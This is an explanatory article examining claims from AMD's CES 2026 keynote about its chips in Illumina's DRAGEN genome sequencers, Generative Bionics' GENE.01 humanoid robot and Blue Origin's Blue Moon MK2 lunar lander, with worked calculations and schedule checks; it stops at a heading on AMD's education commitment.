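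The machine then builds a matching strand on each fragment, one letter at a time. In each round, it washes the slide with letters that carry fluorescent labels. An enzyme adds one letter to every strand, and a chemical block stops it from adding a second. The camera photographs the slide, and software identifies each cluster's new letter from its colour. The machine removes the labels and blocks before the next round. After about 150 rounds, each cluster has produced a "read" of about 150 letters, and the machine usually reads another 150 from the fragment's other end.

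The software also gives every letter a quality score, Q, based on the estimated probability p that the letter is wrong:

Q = −10 × log₁₀(p)

A score of 30 means one error in 1,000 letters. In February, Illumina (2026) announced updates to its largest sequencer, the NovaSeq X, that allow scores of up to 70, or one error in ten million.

Laboratories often read each position in a genome about 30 times, which helps them tell real differences from machine errors and makes it likely that they read both copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. For a genome of three billion letters, that comes to about 90 billion letters. A sample that AMD used to test its processors had 93 billion, in 620 million reads of 150 letters each. With one byte for each letter and another for its quality score, the sample takes up 186 gigabytes.

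### From reads to variants

The reads come from all over the genome in no particular order. In a step called alignment, a program works out where each one belongs by comparing it with a reference genome, a standard sequence that researchers assembled from several people's DNA.

The program then looks for variants, places where the person's DNA differs from the reference. Suppose the reference has an A at some position, but 15 of the 30 reads have a G. If the person had an A on both chromosomes, all 15 Gs would have to be errors. At one error per 1,000 letters, the probability of that is about 10⁻⁴⁵. If the person has an A on one chromosome and a G on the other, each read has an even chance of showing either letter, so the probability of this exact set of reads is (1/2)³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, which makes the second explanation far more likely. If only two reads had a G, the probability of two errors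 would be about 10⁻⁶ and the other probability would still be about 10⁻⁹, so errors would be the better explanation by a factor of about 1,000.

Illumina's analysis software, DRAGEN, uses a more elaborate version of this calculation. *Comprehensive and accurate genome analysis at scale using DRAGEN accelerated algorithms* (Behera, Catreux and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software first assembles the reads around a possible variant into candidate sequences. It calculates how well each read fits each candidate, then combines the probabilities. A machine-learning model rescores the results to remove false variants and recover real ones that the earlier steps rejected.

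People typically have almost five million small differences from the reference genome, most of them harmless. But a single changed letter of DNA can cause a serious illness such as sickle cell disease, so laboratories need a low error rate and a way to check billions of positions.

### Do sequencers really produce more data than YouTube?

Thaysen said that Illumina's sequencers generate more data every day than YouTube, which is plausible if he meant uncompressed data. Pathology in Practice reports that there are 890 NovaSeq X systems, and *Illumina Unveils New Fleet Of Sequencing Instruments* (Borfitz, 2022) reported that each can read 20,000 genomes a year. At full capacity, they would read about 49,000 genomes a day and produce about 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes) of DNA letters and quality scores.

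YouTube said for years that people uploaded 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day. At 8 megabits a second, a typical rate for 1080p video, a day's uploads would total about 2.6 petabytes. The sequencers would produce more than three times as much.

But the video files are already compressed. Illumina advertises compression that makes sequencing files up to five times smaller, which could reduce the 9 petabytes to 1.8. Many sequencers are also idle some of the time, although Illumina's other models add to the total. Thaysen's comparison therefore depends on how he counted the data, which he did not explain on stage.

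### Why an FPGA suits the work

Alignment is one task that suits an FPGA. Comparing every read with all three billion positions in the reference would take too long, so the program looks up short stretches of each read in a table of where they occur. It then scores how well the whole read fits at each of the few candidate positions this leaves, allowing for missing or extra letters.

A standard way to do this is the Smith–Waterman algorithm. It fills in a grid, with the read along one side and a piece of the reference along the other. Each cell contains the score of the best match that ends at that pair of letters:

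S(i, j) = max[0, S(i−1, j−1) + m, S(i−1, j) − g, S(i, j−1) − g]

The number m is positive if the two letters match and negative if they don't, and g is the penalty for skipping a letter. The highest score in the grid marks the best match.

The grid for a 150-letter read and a 200-letter piece of the reference has 30,000 cells. A CPU core might need ten instructions per cell to fetch the neighbouring scores, do the sums, pick the largest and store it. At three billion instructions a second, the core would fill the grid in 100 microseconds.

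On an FPGA, engineers can build a row of 150 small circuits, one for each letter of the read. The reference letters move along the row by one circuit with each tick of the chip's clock, and every circuit they reach calculates one cell per tick. The cells calculated in the same tick lie on a diagonal of the grid and don't depend on each other, so no circuit has to wait. All the reference letters enter the row in the first 200 ticks, and the last letter needs another 149 to reach the end. At 250 million ticks a second, the 349 ticks take 1.4 microseconds. The FPGA is about 70 times faster than the CPU core, although its clock is 12 times slower.

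The example is simplified, because a modern core can calculate several cells at once and an FPGA can hold several rows of circuits, but it gives an idea of the scale. In the example, the core would need 17 hours to score one position for each of 620 million reads, and the row of circuits would need less than 15 minutes. DRAGEN does the entire alignment on FPGAs, and Behera and colleagues report that its server takes about 8 minutes to align a genome that a sequencer has read 35 times.

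Illumina could also speed up alignment by dividing it among many CPU cores, but that would use more power and leave the cores less time for other work. According to Illumina's *Inside DRAGEN and what enables efficient secondary analysis at scale* (2023), the NovaSeq X runs its computer, lasers, heaters and pumps from a single standard power plug. The computer must also stay cool enough not to disturb the chemistry.

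### DRAGEN before and after AMD

DRAGEN came from Edico Genome, a San Diego startup. Edico was originally developing its own chip, according to socalTECH's *Illumina Buys Edico Genome* (2018). A custom chip can be faster than an FPGA, but its circuits are permanent, whereas engineers can update an FPGA as the algorithms improve.

AIwire's *FPGA-Based Genome Processor Bundles Storage* (2017) reported that Edico Genome and Dell EMC were advertising a system that could analyse a genome in as little as 22 minutes, when standard software could take a day. Edico also offered DRAGEN on Amazon's cloud, using Xilinx FPGAs. Illumina bought Edico in May 2018 for $100 million, according to Bio-IT World's *Illumina Announces Acquisition Of Edico Genome* (2018). AMD became a supplier to Illumina when it bought Xilinx in 2022, because Illumina's products already used Xilinx chips.

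Behera and colleagues tested DRAGEN's accuracy on a genome whose variants researchers have already mapped in detail. They compared it with Google's DeepVariant and with GATK, a widely used free toolkit. The programs BWA and Giraffe aligned the reads for these two tools.

| Software | False variants | Missed variants |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 2,735 | 8,722 |
| DeepVariant with Giraffe | 4,980 | 15,021 |
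| DeepVariant with BWA | 3,695 | 24,090 |
| GATK with BWA | 38,622 | 29,163 |

DRAGEN made 43% fewer errors than its closest rival. Most of the paper's authors worked for Illumina, but the benchmark is public, so other researchers can repeat the test. DRAGEN's score, which combines false and missed variants, was 99.85% for small variants but 76.9% for insertions of 50 letters or more, partly because short reads often don't span them. The best rival scored 34.9% on these insertions.

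A CPU running the same algorithm should find the same variants as the FPGA, but Illumina argues that the FPGA's extra speed improves accuracy by letting the company use more demanding algorithms. For example, DRAGEN also compares reads with common variants from 32 people around the world, which helps it place reads that differ from the standard reference.

### Which machines contain AMD chips

The clearest example is the NovaSeq X Plus. When Illumina described its computer in 2023, it had two 48-core EPYC 7552 processors and four Xilinx Alveo U250 FPGA cards. Together they could analyse a genome about every four minutes, or a run of 128 genomes in eight and a half hours. A single computer running standard software would need more than four months for the same run at one genome a day, the upper end of the 2017 figure. Illumina put the computing cost at less than 10 cents per genome, with the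 price of the hardware spread over five years.

DRAGEN also runs inside Illumina's smaller NextSeq 1000, NextSeq 2000 and MiSeq i100 sequencers, but it is less clear which chips they contain. Laboratories can also run DRAGEN in the cloud through AWS, Amazon's cloud division, on F2 machines, which have up to eight AMD FPGAs alongside EPYC processors. According to AWS, AstraZeneca's genomics centre uses DRAGEN and has evaluated F2 machines as replacements for Amazon's older ones. AstraZeneca has also trained drug-design models on AMD GPUs.

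Illumina's long use of these chips in a product that laboratories depend on is stronger evidence than a short trial, but it isn't much evidence of how AMD's chips perform in generative AI. Lisa Su had asked Thaysen how AI was helping Illumina, and he answered partly by describing chips that mostly do alignment and statistics. Illumina's more ambitious AI work is separate. In *2026*, an article from ten days after the keynote, Thaysen (2026) highlighted the Billion Cell Atlas, a project that uses AI to study the biology of disease and find new drugs.

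The sequencers are also a small market for AMD. If all 890 NovaSeq X systems had the same chips as the Plus model, they would contain 1,780 EPYC processors and 3,560 FPGA cards. About 100 Helios racks contain as many CPUs.

### Could Illumina use other companies' chips?

Illumina's *DRAGEN Server* lists two Intel Xeon processors in the server the company sells to laboratories, so DRAGEN does not need AMD's EPYC processors. It does not always need an FPGA either, because Illumina's 2023 tests included a slower version that runs entirely in software.

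Rivals can also analyse genomes without FPGAs. Dell promotes servers that do this with EPYC processors and Sentieon software, and says a preliminary analysis showed costs up to five times lower than with an Nvidia H100 system. If laboratories chose these servers over DRAGEN, AMD might sell fewer FPGAs but more CPUs.

Nvidia is a more direct threat to AMD's place in DRAGEN. In January 2024, Thaysen and Illumina's head of software, Rami Mehio, visited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at his house. Work on moving DRAGEN to Nvidia's GPUs began with that meeting, according to *Illumina, Nvidia Launch AI-Based Genomics Partnership* (Goodpaster, 2025). A year later, the companies had working prototypes that were not yet reliable enough for customers. Mehio expected a version to be available by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether Illumina has released one.

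A GPU version would let hospitals and researchers run DRAGEN on hardware that many data centres already have. It would also allow a fairer comparison between the chips. Illumina said in 2023 that the NovaSeq X's computer was about six times as fast as cloud machines with Nvidia's A100, but the Nvidia machines ran GATK instead of DRAGEN.

Illumina does not appear to have announced new processors for the NovaSeq X in 2026. The February updates increase its output by 40%, which would raise a run of 128 genomes to about 180. The 2023 hardware would need 12 hours to analyse them at four minutes each, so Illumina may not need to replace it. In April, Illumina (2026) released DRAGEN 4.5, which analyses difficult parts of the genome better. In October, Illumina (2026) launched the BioInsight Platform, which brings its software together. Illumina's *因美纳扩展BioInsight Platform软件产品组合，加速从测序到科学发现的进程*, a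 Chinese press release from later that month, introduced a product called DRAGEN Ultra, but it is unclear which chips it uses.

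## What do AMD processors do in Generative Bionics' humanoid robot?

Generative Bionics plans to use AMD's embedded processors for GENE.01's balance, touch and vision, and AMD's data-centre chips to train the robot's software. When Daniele Pucci unveiled the robot at CES, it was still a design. The company had a working prototype by July 2026, but its first shipyard tests are now due in early 2027. By early December there was no sign that the company had manufactured a commercial humanoid or put one to work for a steelmaker.

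### From iCub to GENE.01

Generative Bionics grew out of the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), a research centre in Genoa. Pucci and three colleagues founded the company in July 2024, and about 70 engineers joined it from the institute, according to IIT. The company builds on three earlier IIT robots that Pucci named on stage.

The first, iCub, is about the size of a small child. IIT designed it for research on how robots can learn by handling things, and shared the plans with other laboratories. Experiments with iCub showed that engineers could cover much of a robot's body with touch sensors. By combining these with force sensors in the limbs, they could estimate where someone was pushing the robot and how hard.

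IIT developed ergoCub with INAIL, Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents, to help people with physical work. The team described the robot in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026. Engineers model both the robot and the person working with it, then adjust the robot's body and control software together (Generative Bionics, 2026). When the two carry a box, for example, the length of the robot's arms affects how far the person has to bend. The engineers aim to improve the person's posture as well as the robot's walking.

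The third robot, iRonCub, has four jet engines and lifted itself about 50 centimetres off the ground in 2025. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the force of the air on its moving limbs. IIT says the methods can help humanoids adapt to high temperatures and difficult outdoor conditions.

These projects are good evidence that the team can design humanoids, but weaker evidence that it can manufacture them in large numbers. IIT built 60 iCubs between 2009 and 2020, about five a year, according to Wired Italia's *Io, e i robot. Intervista Daniele Pucci, fondatore di Generative Bionics*.

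### Why balance can't wait for a data centre

A robot stays upright by running a control loop: it reads its sensors, calculates a response, sends commands to its motors and starts again. Pucci said on stage that the loops for touch, balance and safety "cannot wait for the cloud". He gave no timings for GENE.01, but these are typical of walking robots:

| Layer | Time per cycle | Job |
|---|---|---|
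| Motors | 0.1 milliseconds or less | Adjust the electric current to produce the right force |
| Joints, balance and touch | 1 to 10 milliseconds | Keep the robot upright and respond to contact |
| Vision | About 33 milliseconds | Find people, objects and obstacles in camera images |
| Planning | A second or more | Choose the next task and the steps it requires |

Each layer sets targets for the faster one above it in the table. For example, the planner might select a doorway for the robot to walk through, while the balance loop makes hundreds of small corrections on the way there.

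Suppose someone bumps into a robot that is standing still. Its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, and the bump sets it moving forward at 0.3 metres a second. Engineers can tell whether the robot will stay up from its capture point, the spot on the floor where it has to press to bring itself to rest:

capture point = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/h)

Here x is how far the centre of mass is in front of the ankle (zero at first), v is its speed, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. So ω is about 3.3 per second, and the capture point is 9.1 centimetres in front of the ankle. If the toes reach 12 centimetres forward, the robot can stop itself by pressing down with them.

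But until the motors respond, the robot keeps tipping, and the distance to the capture point grows in proportion to e^(ωt). With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the distance reaches only 9.4 centimetres. If the robot also has to wait 50 milliseconds for a reply from a data centre, it grows to 11.1 centimetres, which leaves little margin. The capture point passes the toes after 84 milliseconds, and the robot must then step or fall.

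A data centre could therefore keep this robot from falling if the connection were always fast. But a wireless link that usually takes 50 milliseconds may sometimes take 200, and by then the capture point would be 17.6 centimetres away. The headline of Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) quotes Pucci making a similar distinction between a machine that is "clever on average" and one that is safe in the worst case.

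The planning layer can tolerate these delays as long as the robot can stand safely while it waits. Pucci told Wired Italia that whether a robot needs a cloud connection will depend on the job. The company wants to train a large model that predicts the results of actions, then use it to train a smaller model for each kind of robot to run on board.

### Which AMD chip does which job

In January, Generative Bionics said AMD's FPGA-based electronics would combine touch, vision and force data at high frequency, according to Analytics Insight's *Generative Bionics Unveils GENE.01 During AMD Opening Keynote at CES 2026* (2026). FPGAs suit this work because they can process signals from many patches of the robot's skin at once and finish within a known number of clock cycles. AMD's *Fast, Efficient Processing, From Real-Time Control to AI Reasoning* also recommends FPGAs and adaptive chips for controlling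 robots' joints.

Versal AI Edge, the adaptive chip Pucci named, can also run AI models. The second generation prepares sensor data, runs a model on it and processes the result, all on one chip (Uhm, 2024, *AMD Enables Single-Chip Intelligence for AI-Driven Embedded Systems*). In a robot, this saves the time and power needed to pass camera images between chips.

Ryzen AI Embedded combines a CPU, a GPU and an NPU. Lisa Su said robots need CPUs to control and coordinate their movement, and accelerators to process what they see. Ryzen AI Embedded could do both, and would probably also run the planning software. Generative Bionics has not published a diagram of GENE.01's electronics, so the exact division of work between Ryzen and Versal is unclear.

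The data-centre GPUs, which stay outside the robot, simulate many copies of it at once, each practising on a slightly different floor or with a different load. In one hour at normal speed, 4,000 copies would gather more than five months of experience between them. Engineers then load the trained model onto the robot, which only has to run it.

Most of this was still a plan in January. Pucci spoke as if AMD's chips were already powering the robot, but the company's announcement called GENE.01 a "concept". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Generative bionics* (2026) later reported that the robot had still been at the design stage. Electronic Specifier's *What has AMD launched at CES 2026?* described the partnership as a collaboration "to develop" the robot.

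Ryzen AI Embedded was also new. AMD introduced the family on the day of the keynote but launched only P100 models with four to six CPU cores that day. Customers received samples of the other series, the X100, from June, and AMD (2026) expected volume production in the fourth quarter. A robot designed around the X100 could hardly have gone into mass production before the end of the year.

The July prototype probably contains AMD chips, since AMD is an investor and showed the robot at its own event, but Generative Bionics didn't name any in its announcement.

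### How the skin and the shoe work

GENE.01's skin consists of metal plates separated by a soft, non-conducting layer. The plates form a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Its capacitance is inversely proportional to the gap between the plates, so if a finger squeezes a 2-millimetre layer to 1.8 millimetres, the capacitance rises by 11%. Software can calculate the force from this change and the layer's stiffness.

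The robot also has sensors that measure force and twist in all three dimensions. A sensor like this in the shoulder can measure the total load on an arm but often cannot distinguish a hold on the wrist from a lean on the elbow, so the robot's skin is needed to locate the contact.

Touch also helps with training. A worker can guide the robot's arm through a task by hand while the sensors record how much force the task needs. A video of someone picking up a glass shows how the hand moves but not how tightly it grips.

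Pucci said the company had put the same tactile sensors into a shoe for patients recovering their ability to walk. Sensors under the heel and the front of the foot can show that someone is avoiding putting weight on one leg. A robot with this information could offer more support at the right moment. Pucci said the shoe was already in use in healthcare and helped patients "recover better and faster", but he gave no trial results.

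### Does touch make the robot safer to work beside?

A short reaction time should help, especially if the robot can detect people before it touches them. Generative Bionics says that GENE.01's skin senses proximity as well as contact. For example, an arm that is moving at 1 metre a second and can brake at 10 metres per second squared needs 5 centimetres to stop, plus 1 centimetre for a reaction time of 10 milliseconds. If the skin detects only contact, the arm could push up to 6 centimetres further into whoever is in the way. If the skin detects a person from 10 centimetres away, the arm stops 4 centimetres short of them. With a reaction time of 60 milliseconds, the arm would need 11 centimetres to stop and would still hit them.

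The benefit therefore depends on the skin's range and the robot's reaction time. Humanoid.guide's *Generative Bionics details Gene.01 smart skin humanoid* notes that the company has published little about either, or about safety certification, and concludes that its claims are not yet a "validated factory safety case". University of Genoa (2025) similarly claims that its own combination of touch and proximity sensors lets people work safely in direct contact with robots, but it is a sheet promoting the technology. There seems to be no published study of whether skin like GENE.01's reduces injuries.

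Touch sensing also can't make it safe to cut a humanoid's power in an emergency. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually just stop, but a humanoid needs power to stay standing, and without it may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Robotics & Automation News reports that GENE.01 has safety controls independent of its AI, and that international safety standards specifically for humanoids are still in development. New European machinery rules take effect on 20 January 2027, around the time GENE.01 is due to enter a shipyard.

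### What the company had built by December 2026

Pucci told the CES audience that the company's first commercial humanoid "will be manufactured in the second half of 2026". In a written statement that day, he promised a launch in the fourth quarter. He later told Wired Italia that the basic platform, which the company will adapt for different jobs, would reach the market by the end of the year.

The company moved quickly at first. On 20 July, six months after showing the concept, it presented what it called a fully functional GENE.01, and two days later it took the robot to AMD's event in San Francisco. It also published a free digital model of the robot, which developers can install with one command and use to test their software in simulation. They can't use the model to check whether the real robot works as well as the simulated one.

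The working prototype is still some way from a commercial product. In April, Italdesign (2026), an Italian design and engineering company, announced that it would help prepare the robot's exterior for a pre-series, a small batch built before full production. Generative Bionics has also hired a former Ferrari plant manager to run production and is working with the German company Synapticon on motors and their controls. Generative Bionics told Wired Italia that it wanted to open a factory in Italy for the pre-series but had not chosen a site for mass production.

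Generative Bionics' first industrial customer is the shipbuilder Fincantieri, which wants a humanoid that can weld. The robot will have welding tools instead of hands. It will have to climb over beams and pipes to reach each joint, and its welds will have to pass inspection. Fincantieri scheduled the first tests at its Sestri Ponente shipyard in Genoa for the end of 2026, and the robot is due to perform useful functions within the first two years of a four-year programme.

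By 6 December, the first tests had slipped to the first quarter of 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News. That is a short delay for a difficult project, but the same article puts pre-series production and commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, at least a year later than the launch Pucci promised at CES. Those dates may apply only to the welding robot, in which case Generative Bionics could still sell the basic platform sooner. The company does not appear to have announced a sale or delivery of either.

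The steel project is even harder to trace. Pucci said the company was "already working with" a leading steel manufacturer to deploy robots in places where safety is critical, but did not name the manufacturer. It could be Duferco, a steel group that has invested in the company. There seems to have been no news of a deployment since. In July the company called the shipyard its first industrial use case, so the steelworks presumably did not come first.

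Other companies are well ahead of Generative Bionics. On the same day as AMD's keynote, Boston Dynamics (2026) unveiled the product version of its Atlas humanoid. It said production would begin immediately and that customers had reserved every robot it would deploy in 2026. An earlier humanoid, Figure 02, had worked for 11 months at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to a sponsored article in Steel Industry News. The research firm Counterpoint expected manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. However, BMW starts its robots on well-defined, repetitive tasks, which are much easier than welding inside a half-built ship.

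## What will AMD chips do in Blue Origin's lunar lander?

AMD's Versal chips are due to run the flight computers of Blue Moon MK2, the lander in which Blue Origin plans to take astronauts to the Moon. At CES, John Couluris said that development versions of these computers had completed a simulated landing. By early December 2026 no MK2 had flown, and Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket had been out of service since one exploded on the launch pad in May. NASA still aims to land astronauts in 2028, but it has not decided whether MK2 or SpaceX's Starship will take them first. A crewed MK2 landing that year now looks unlikely.

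### The two landers

Blue Origin is the space company of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Its smaller lander, MK1, carries cargo but no crew. It is about 8 metres tall, weighs 21,350 kilograms at launch and can deliver up to 3,000 kilograms, according to *Blue Moon (spacecraft)*. Blue Origin is also using it to test technology for MK2.

MK2 is twice as tall and has three engines that burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, according to *NASA's Human Landing System*, a set of slides by Creech, the manager of NASA's lander programme. The astronauts will leave Earth in the Orion capsule and dock with the lander near the Moon. Two of them will then go down to the surface and live in a cabin at the base of the lander, using a ladder to get in and out.

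### What the computer does on the way down

The Moon has no air, so parachutes don't work and a lander's engines have to do all the braking. A lander in low orbit moves at about 1.7 kilometres a second. If its engines slow it by an average of 3 metres a second every second, the descent takes more than nine minutes.

Throughout that time, the flight computer repeats the same steps many times a second. It estimates the lander's position and speed from motion sensors and corrects the estimate with cameras and an altimeter. Then it calculates how hard the engines should push and in which direction, and sends commands to the engines and the small thrusters that turn the lander.

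As with a robot's balance, a correct answer that arrives late can be useless. Suppose a lander is falling at 50 metres a second, and its engines at full power can slow it by 4 metres per second squared. The Moon's gravity cancels 1.6 of that, so the lander slows at 2.4 metres per second squared and needs 521 metres to stop. If the computer freezes for one second at that height before firing the engines, the lander speeds up slightly and has only 470 metres left. It hits the ground at 20 metres a second, or about 73 kilometres an hour.

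Real landers keep some thrust in reserve, and engineers design their computers to recover quickly. Apollo 11's computer overloaded and restarted several times during its 1969 descent, but it dropped less urgent tasks and kept steering. Couluris said Blue Origin's computers must be "reliable, deterministic, and resilient". A deterministic computer always finishes a task within a known time.

### How radiation upsets a chip

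Outside the Earth's magnetic field, fast particles from the Sun and distant exploding stars constantly pass through a spacecraft, harming its chips both gradually and suddenly.

Radiation slowly damages a chip by building up electric charge in its insulating layers. Transistors begin to leak current or switch at the wrong voltage, and eventually the chip fails. On the Moon's surface, a detector on China's Chang'e 4 lander measured a dose in silicon of about 13 micrograys an hour, or roughly 12 rads a year. Many space chips can tolerate tens of thousands of rads. Solar storms and the Earth's radiation belts can add far more than this steady background, but slow damage is still a smaller problem for a lander that works for a few weeks than for a satellite that has to last 15 years.

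Sudden errors are the greater danger during a landing. A single particle can leave enough charge in a memory cell to turn a 0 into a 1. If the cell holds part of the lander's altitude, that could change 500 metres to 1,012. A particle can also cause a latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that may burn it out unless another circuit quickly cuts the power.

Adaptive chips such as Versal have an extra weakness because memory cells also store the layout of their FPGA circuits. A flipped bit in an ordinary processor corrupts a number or an instruction, but in an FPGA it can rewire the circuit that does the calculation, which then keeps producing wrong results until something restores the bit.

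Shielding stops some of the particles, but the most energetic ones go through any thickness of metal a lander could practically carry, so designers assume errors will happen. One common method adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the memory correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. FPGAs can also "scrub" their layout, which means repeatedly reading it and repairing any changes.

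### Three computers and a vote

These methods miss some errors, so many spacecraft also carry several computers that do the same calculation and vote on the result. Suppose there are three, and each has a probability p of being wrong in a given interval, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if any two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

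With p at 0.001, this comes to 0.000002998, or about 3 in a million. The vote makes errors more than 300 times rarer.

The improvement matters because a descent consists of many intervals. If each interval lasts a second, a single computer has a 45% chance of making at least one error in ten minutes. With three computers that recover from each error before the next interval, the chance that the majority is ever wrong falls to about 0.2%. Engineers would require far lower error rates, but the same arithmetic applies.

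The formula holds only if the computers fail independently. Suppose 1% of each computer's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply. That cause alone makes the majority wrong 10 times in a million, which raises the total from 3 to about 13. Identical software is a common source of shared failures. Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its main and backup guidance units failed on the same calculation within a fraction of a second of each other.

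Couluris did not say how many computers MK2 will have or whether they will vote. The processor cores in second-generation Versal chips can run in lockstep, meaning two cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. A mismatch reveals an error but not which core made it, so the lander would need another computer to take over.

### The chip that Couluris called "Versal II"

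AMD has identified this chip as the Versal AI Edge Gen 2, the second generation of the family that Generative Bionics specified for its robot. It could run a lander's guidance software, read its sensors and process its camera images without separate chips. That saves weight and power, which Couluris gave as reasons for choosing the chip.

He also said that AMD's architecture tolerates the radiation of deep space, but he gave no test results. AMD sells versions of the first-generation Versal for spacecraft and has tested them in particle beams. It is unclear whether the second-generation chip has been through the same tests. Smaller transistors need less charge to flip but are also smaller targets, so engineers can't predict a new chip's error rate from an old one's alone. The second generation was barely in production when Couluris spoke, so it can have had little, if any, record in space.

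Lisa Su also told the audience that AMD's adaptive computing lets the Perseverance rover operate autonomously on Mars. The rover uses a Xilinx Virtex-5QV, an FPGA with memory cells designed to resist flipped bits. AMD bought Xilinx in 2022, a year after the rover landed. During the landing, the chip helped match camera images to a map so the spacecraft could avoid dangerous ground. It now processes images for the self-driving system, which assessed 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Martian year.

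Su's claim is fair, although the rover's main computer uses BAE Systems' RAD750 processor. Perseverance is good evidence that FPGAs can do this kind of work far from Earth, and that the Xilinx engineers AMD acquired knew how to build them for space. It is weak evidence of how well Versal resists radiation, because the Virtex-5QV is a much older and quite different chip.

### What the simulated landing tested

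Blue Origin began talking to AMD about the chip only a few months before CES. In that time, AMD shipped the first units and Blue Origin built development computers around them. Couluris said the computers were "flying in our vehicle test bed", a phrase AMD has repeated. He almost certainly meant a laboratory set-up, since Blue Origin had not yet launched a lander of either kind.

Over the holidays, a team used the full set of flight computers to simulate a landing on the Moon. In tests like this, another computer calculates how the lander would move, sends the flight computer the matching sensor readings and receives its engine commands. Engineers can find out whether the software works on the new chip and responds in time, but not how radiation affects the chip or how real sensors behave when the engines blow dust around.

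Couluris mentioned only one successful landing, which is also very little evidence of reliability. As a rule of thumb, if n tests all succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the computer fails less than once in 1,000 landings, they would need about 3,000 successes in a row under realistically varied conditions. The landing was a good result for a few months' work, and Couluris said it had saved "months and months of schedule", though he did not say what the original schedule was.

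Flying the chip on MK2 was still a plan. Couluris said the computers would "eventually" power the lander, and Creech lists the final release of Blue Origin's flight software among the milestones for late 2026 to early 2028. MK1's first flight will probably not test AMD's computer, because Blue Origin unveiled the finished MK1 in December 2025, soon after the talks with AMD began, and Couluris linked the new computers only to MK2.

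### AI as a copilot, and on the far side of the Moon

Couluris proposed an AI "copilot" that would identify landing sites and watch for hazards while the astronauts fly, but he did not say that Blue Origin had built one. Perseverance's landing system did part of this job by comparing camera images with a map of safe areas that people had prepared in advance. A neural network could also recognise boulders too small to appear on any map. But it can make mistakes that are hard to predict, so it would be easier to trust as an adviser to a pilot than in sole control.

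Couluris's other idea was to put a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon, where the Moon blocks radio noise from Earth. AI on a lander there would study the signals and work out where the next vehicle should land. He said sending everything back to Earth causes a delay that "really hurts our ability to explore".

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Earth and the Moon. The far side never faces the Earth, so signals to it must also pass through a relay satellite, and a round trip takes roughly three seconds. A lander descending at 50 metres a second would fall 150 metres in that time, so a controller on Earth could not steer it around a boulder. A rover that had to wait for instructions at every rock would also make slow progress.

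The delay matters much less for choosing the next landing site, because preparing another lander takes months. The volume of data is a better reason to process it on the Moon. A receiver that covers frequencies up to 50 megahertz has to take at least 100 million samples a second, which is 800 megabits a second at one byte per sample. That is a lot to send through a relay satellite that also serves other missions. But a simple program could record the average strength of 4,096 frequency bands once a second, at 4 bytes per band, and cut the data by a factor of about 6,000 without any AI. AI would be more useful for spotting unusual signals that such averages hide.

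### Will MK2 carry astronauts in 2028?

MK1 has to fly first, and it is late. Blue Origin had planned to launch it on New Glenn's third flight, in early 2026, according to CSIS's *How Important Is Blue Origin’s Second New Glenn Launch*. The lander passed a test in a vacuum chamber at NASA's space centre in Houston, but the rocket's third flight took off on 19 April without it. Blue Origin then aimed to launch it in the autumn.

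On 28 May a New Glenn exploded while Blue Origin was testing its engines on the pad at Cape Canaveral. No lander was on board. The company traced the failure to an oxygen valve in one engine and is modifying the valve, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). The blast also wrecked much of the equipment at the pad. In June Blue Origin promised to fly again by the end of the year, but in November it moved the date to January 2027. The new date is only about ten days later than its internal target, according to a source quoted in 凤凰网's *蓝色起源新格伦火箭复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026), and is a fast recovery from such a large explosion.

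NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called for the MK1 lander to fly on another launcher rather than wait for the rocket, Spaceflight Now reported in *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026). It is unclear whether NASA found one, and MK1 does not appear to have flown by early December.

NASA has rearranged Artemis, its programme to return people to the Moon, since Couluris spoke in January. At the time, NASA had assigned MK2 to Artemis V, which it hoped to fly in 2030, so his "as early as 2028" was more ambitious than the official plan. NASA later moved Artemis V forward to late 2028 and made Artemis IV, in early 2028, the first landing, according to jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA’s Apollo-style Artemis rejig*. The Artemis III crew will stay in Earth orbit and practise docking Orion with test versions of both companies' landers.

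NASA repeated the 2028 target in October. It will not choose between the two landers until testing makes the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Astronauts could therefore reach the Moon in 2028 in a Starship, without any AMD chip from Blue Origin's programme.

Before MK2 can carry them, Blue Origin has to get New Glenn flying, land MK1, dock a test version of MK2 with Orion and land a complete MK2 without a crew. Creech's slides include the launch of that uncrewed MK2 in a timeline that ends in the first quarter of 2028. Even if the mission succeeds, engineers would have very little time to fix any problems before Artemis IV. According to jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won’t fly*, NASA's inspector general has also warned that the uncrewed landings will not follow the full course of a crewed mission.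 Some manoeuvres would therefore happen for the first time with people on board.

Refuelling may have become less of an obstacle. In the spring, Scientific American reported that either lander would need about a dozen tanker flights to refuel in Earth orbit, which nobody has done on that scale. Both companies have since changed their designs and operating plans, according to *Artemis 4* (2026), a German version of a NASA press release. Creech lists a tanker flight and a fuel-transfer test among SpaceX's milestones but neither among Blue Origin's, so MK2 may be able to make its first landings without them.

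The schedule is still very tight. By April NASA had moved Artemis III to late 2027, and it wants to fly a mission about every ten months, according to *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026). If Artemis III flew in November 2027 and NASA kept to that pace, Artemis IV would follow in September 2028 and Artemis V in July 2029. MK2 would then carry a crew in 2028 only if NASA chose it over Starship for Artemis IV and there were no further delays.

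## What does AMD's $150 million education commitment pay for?

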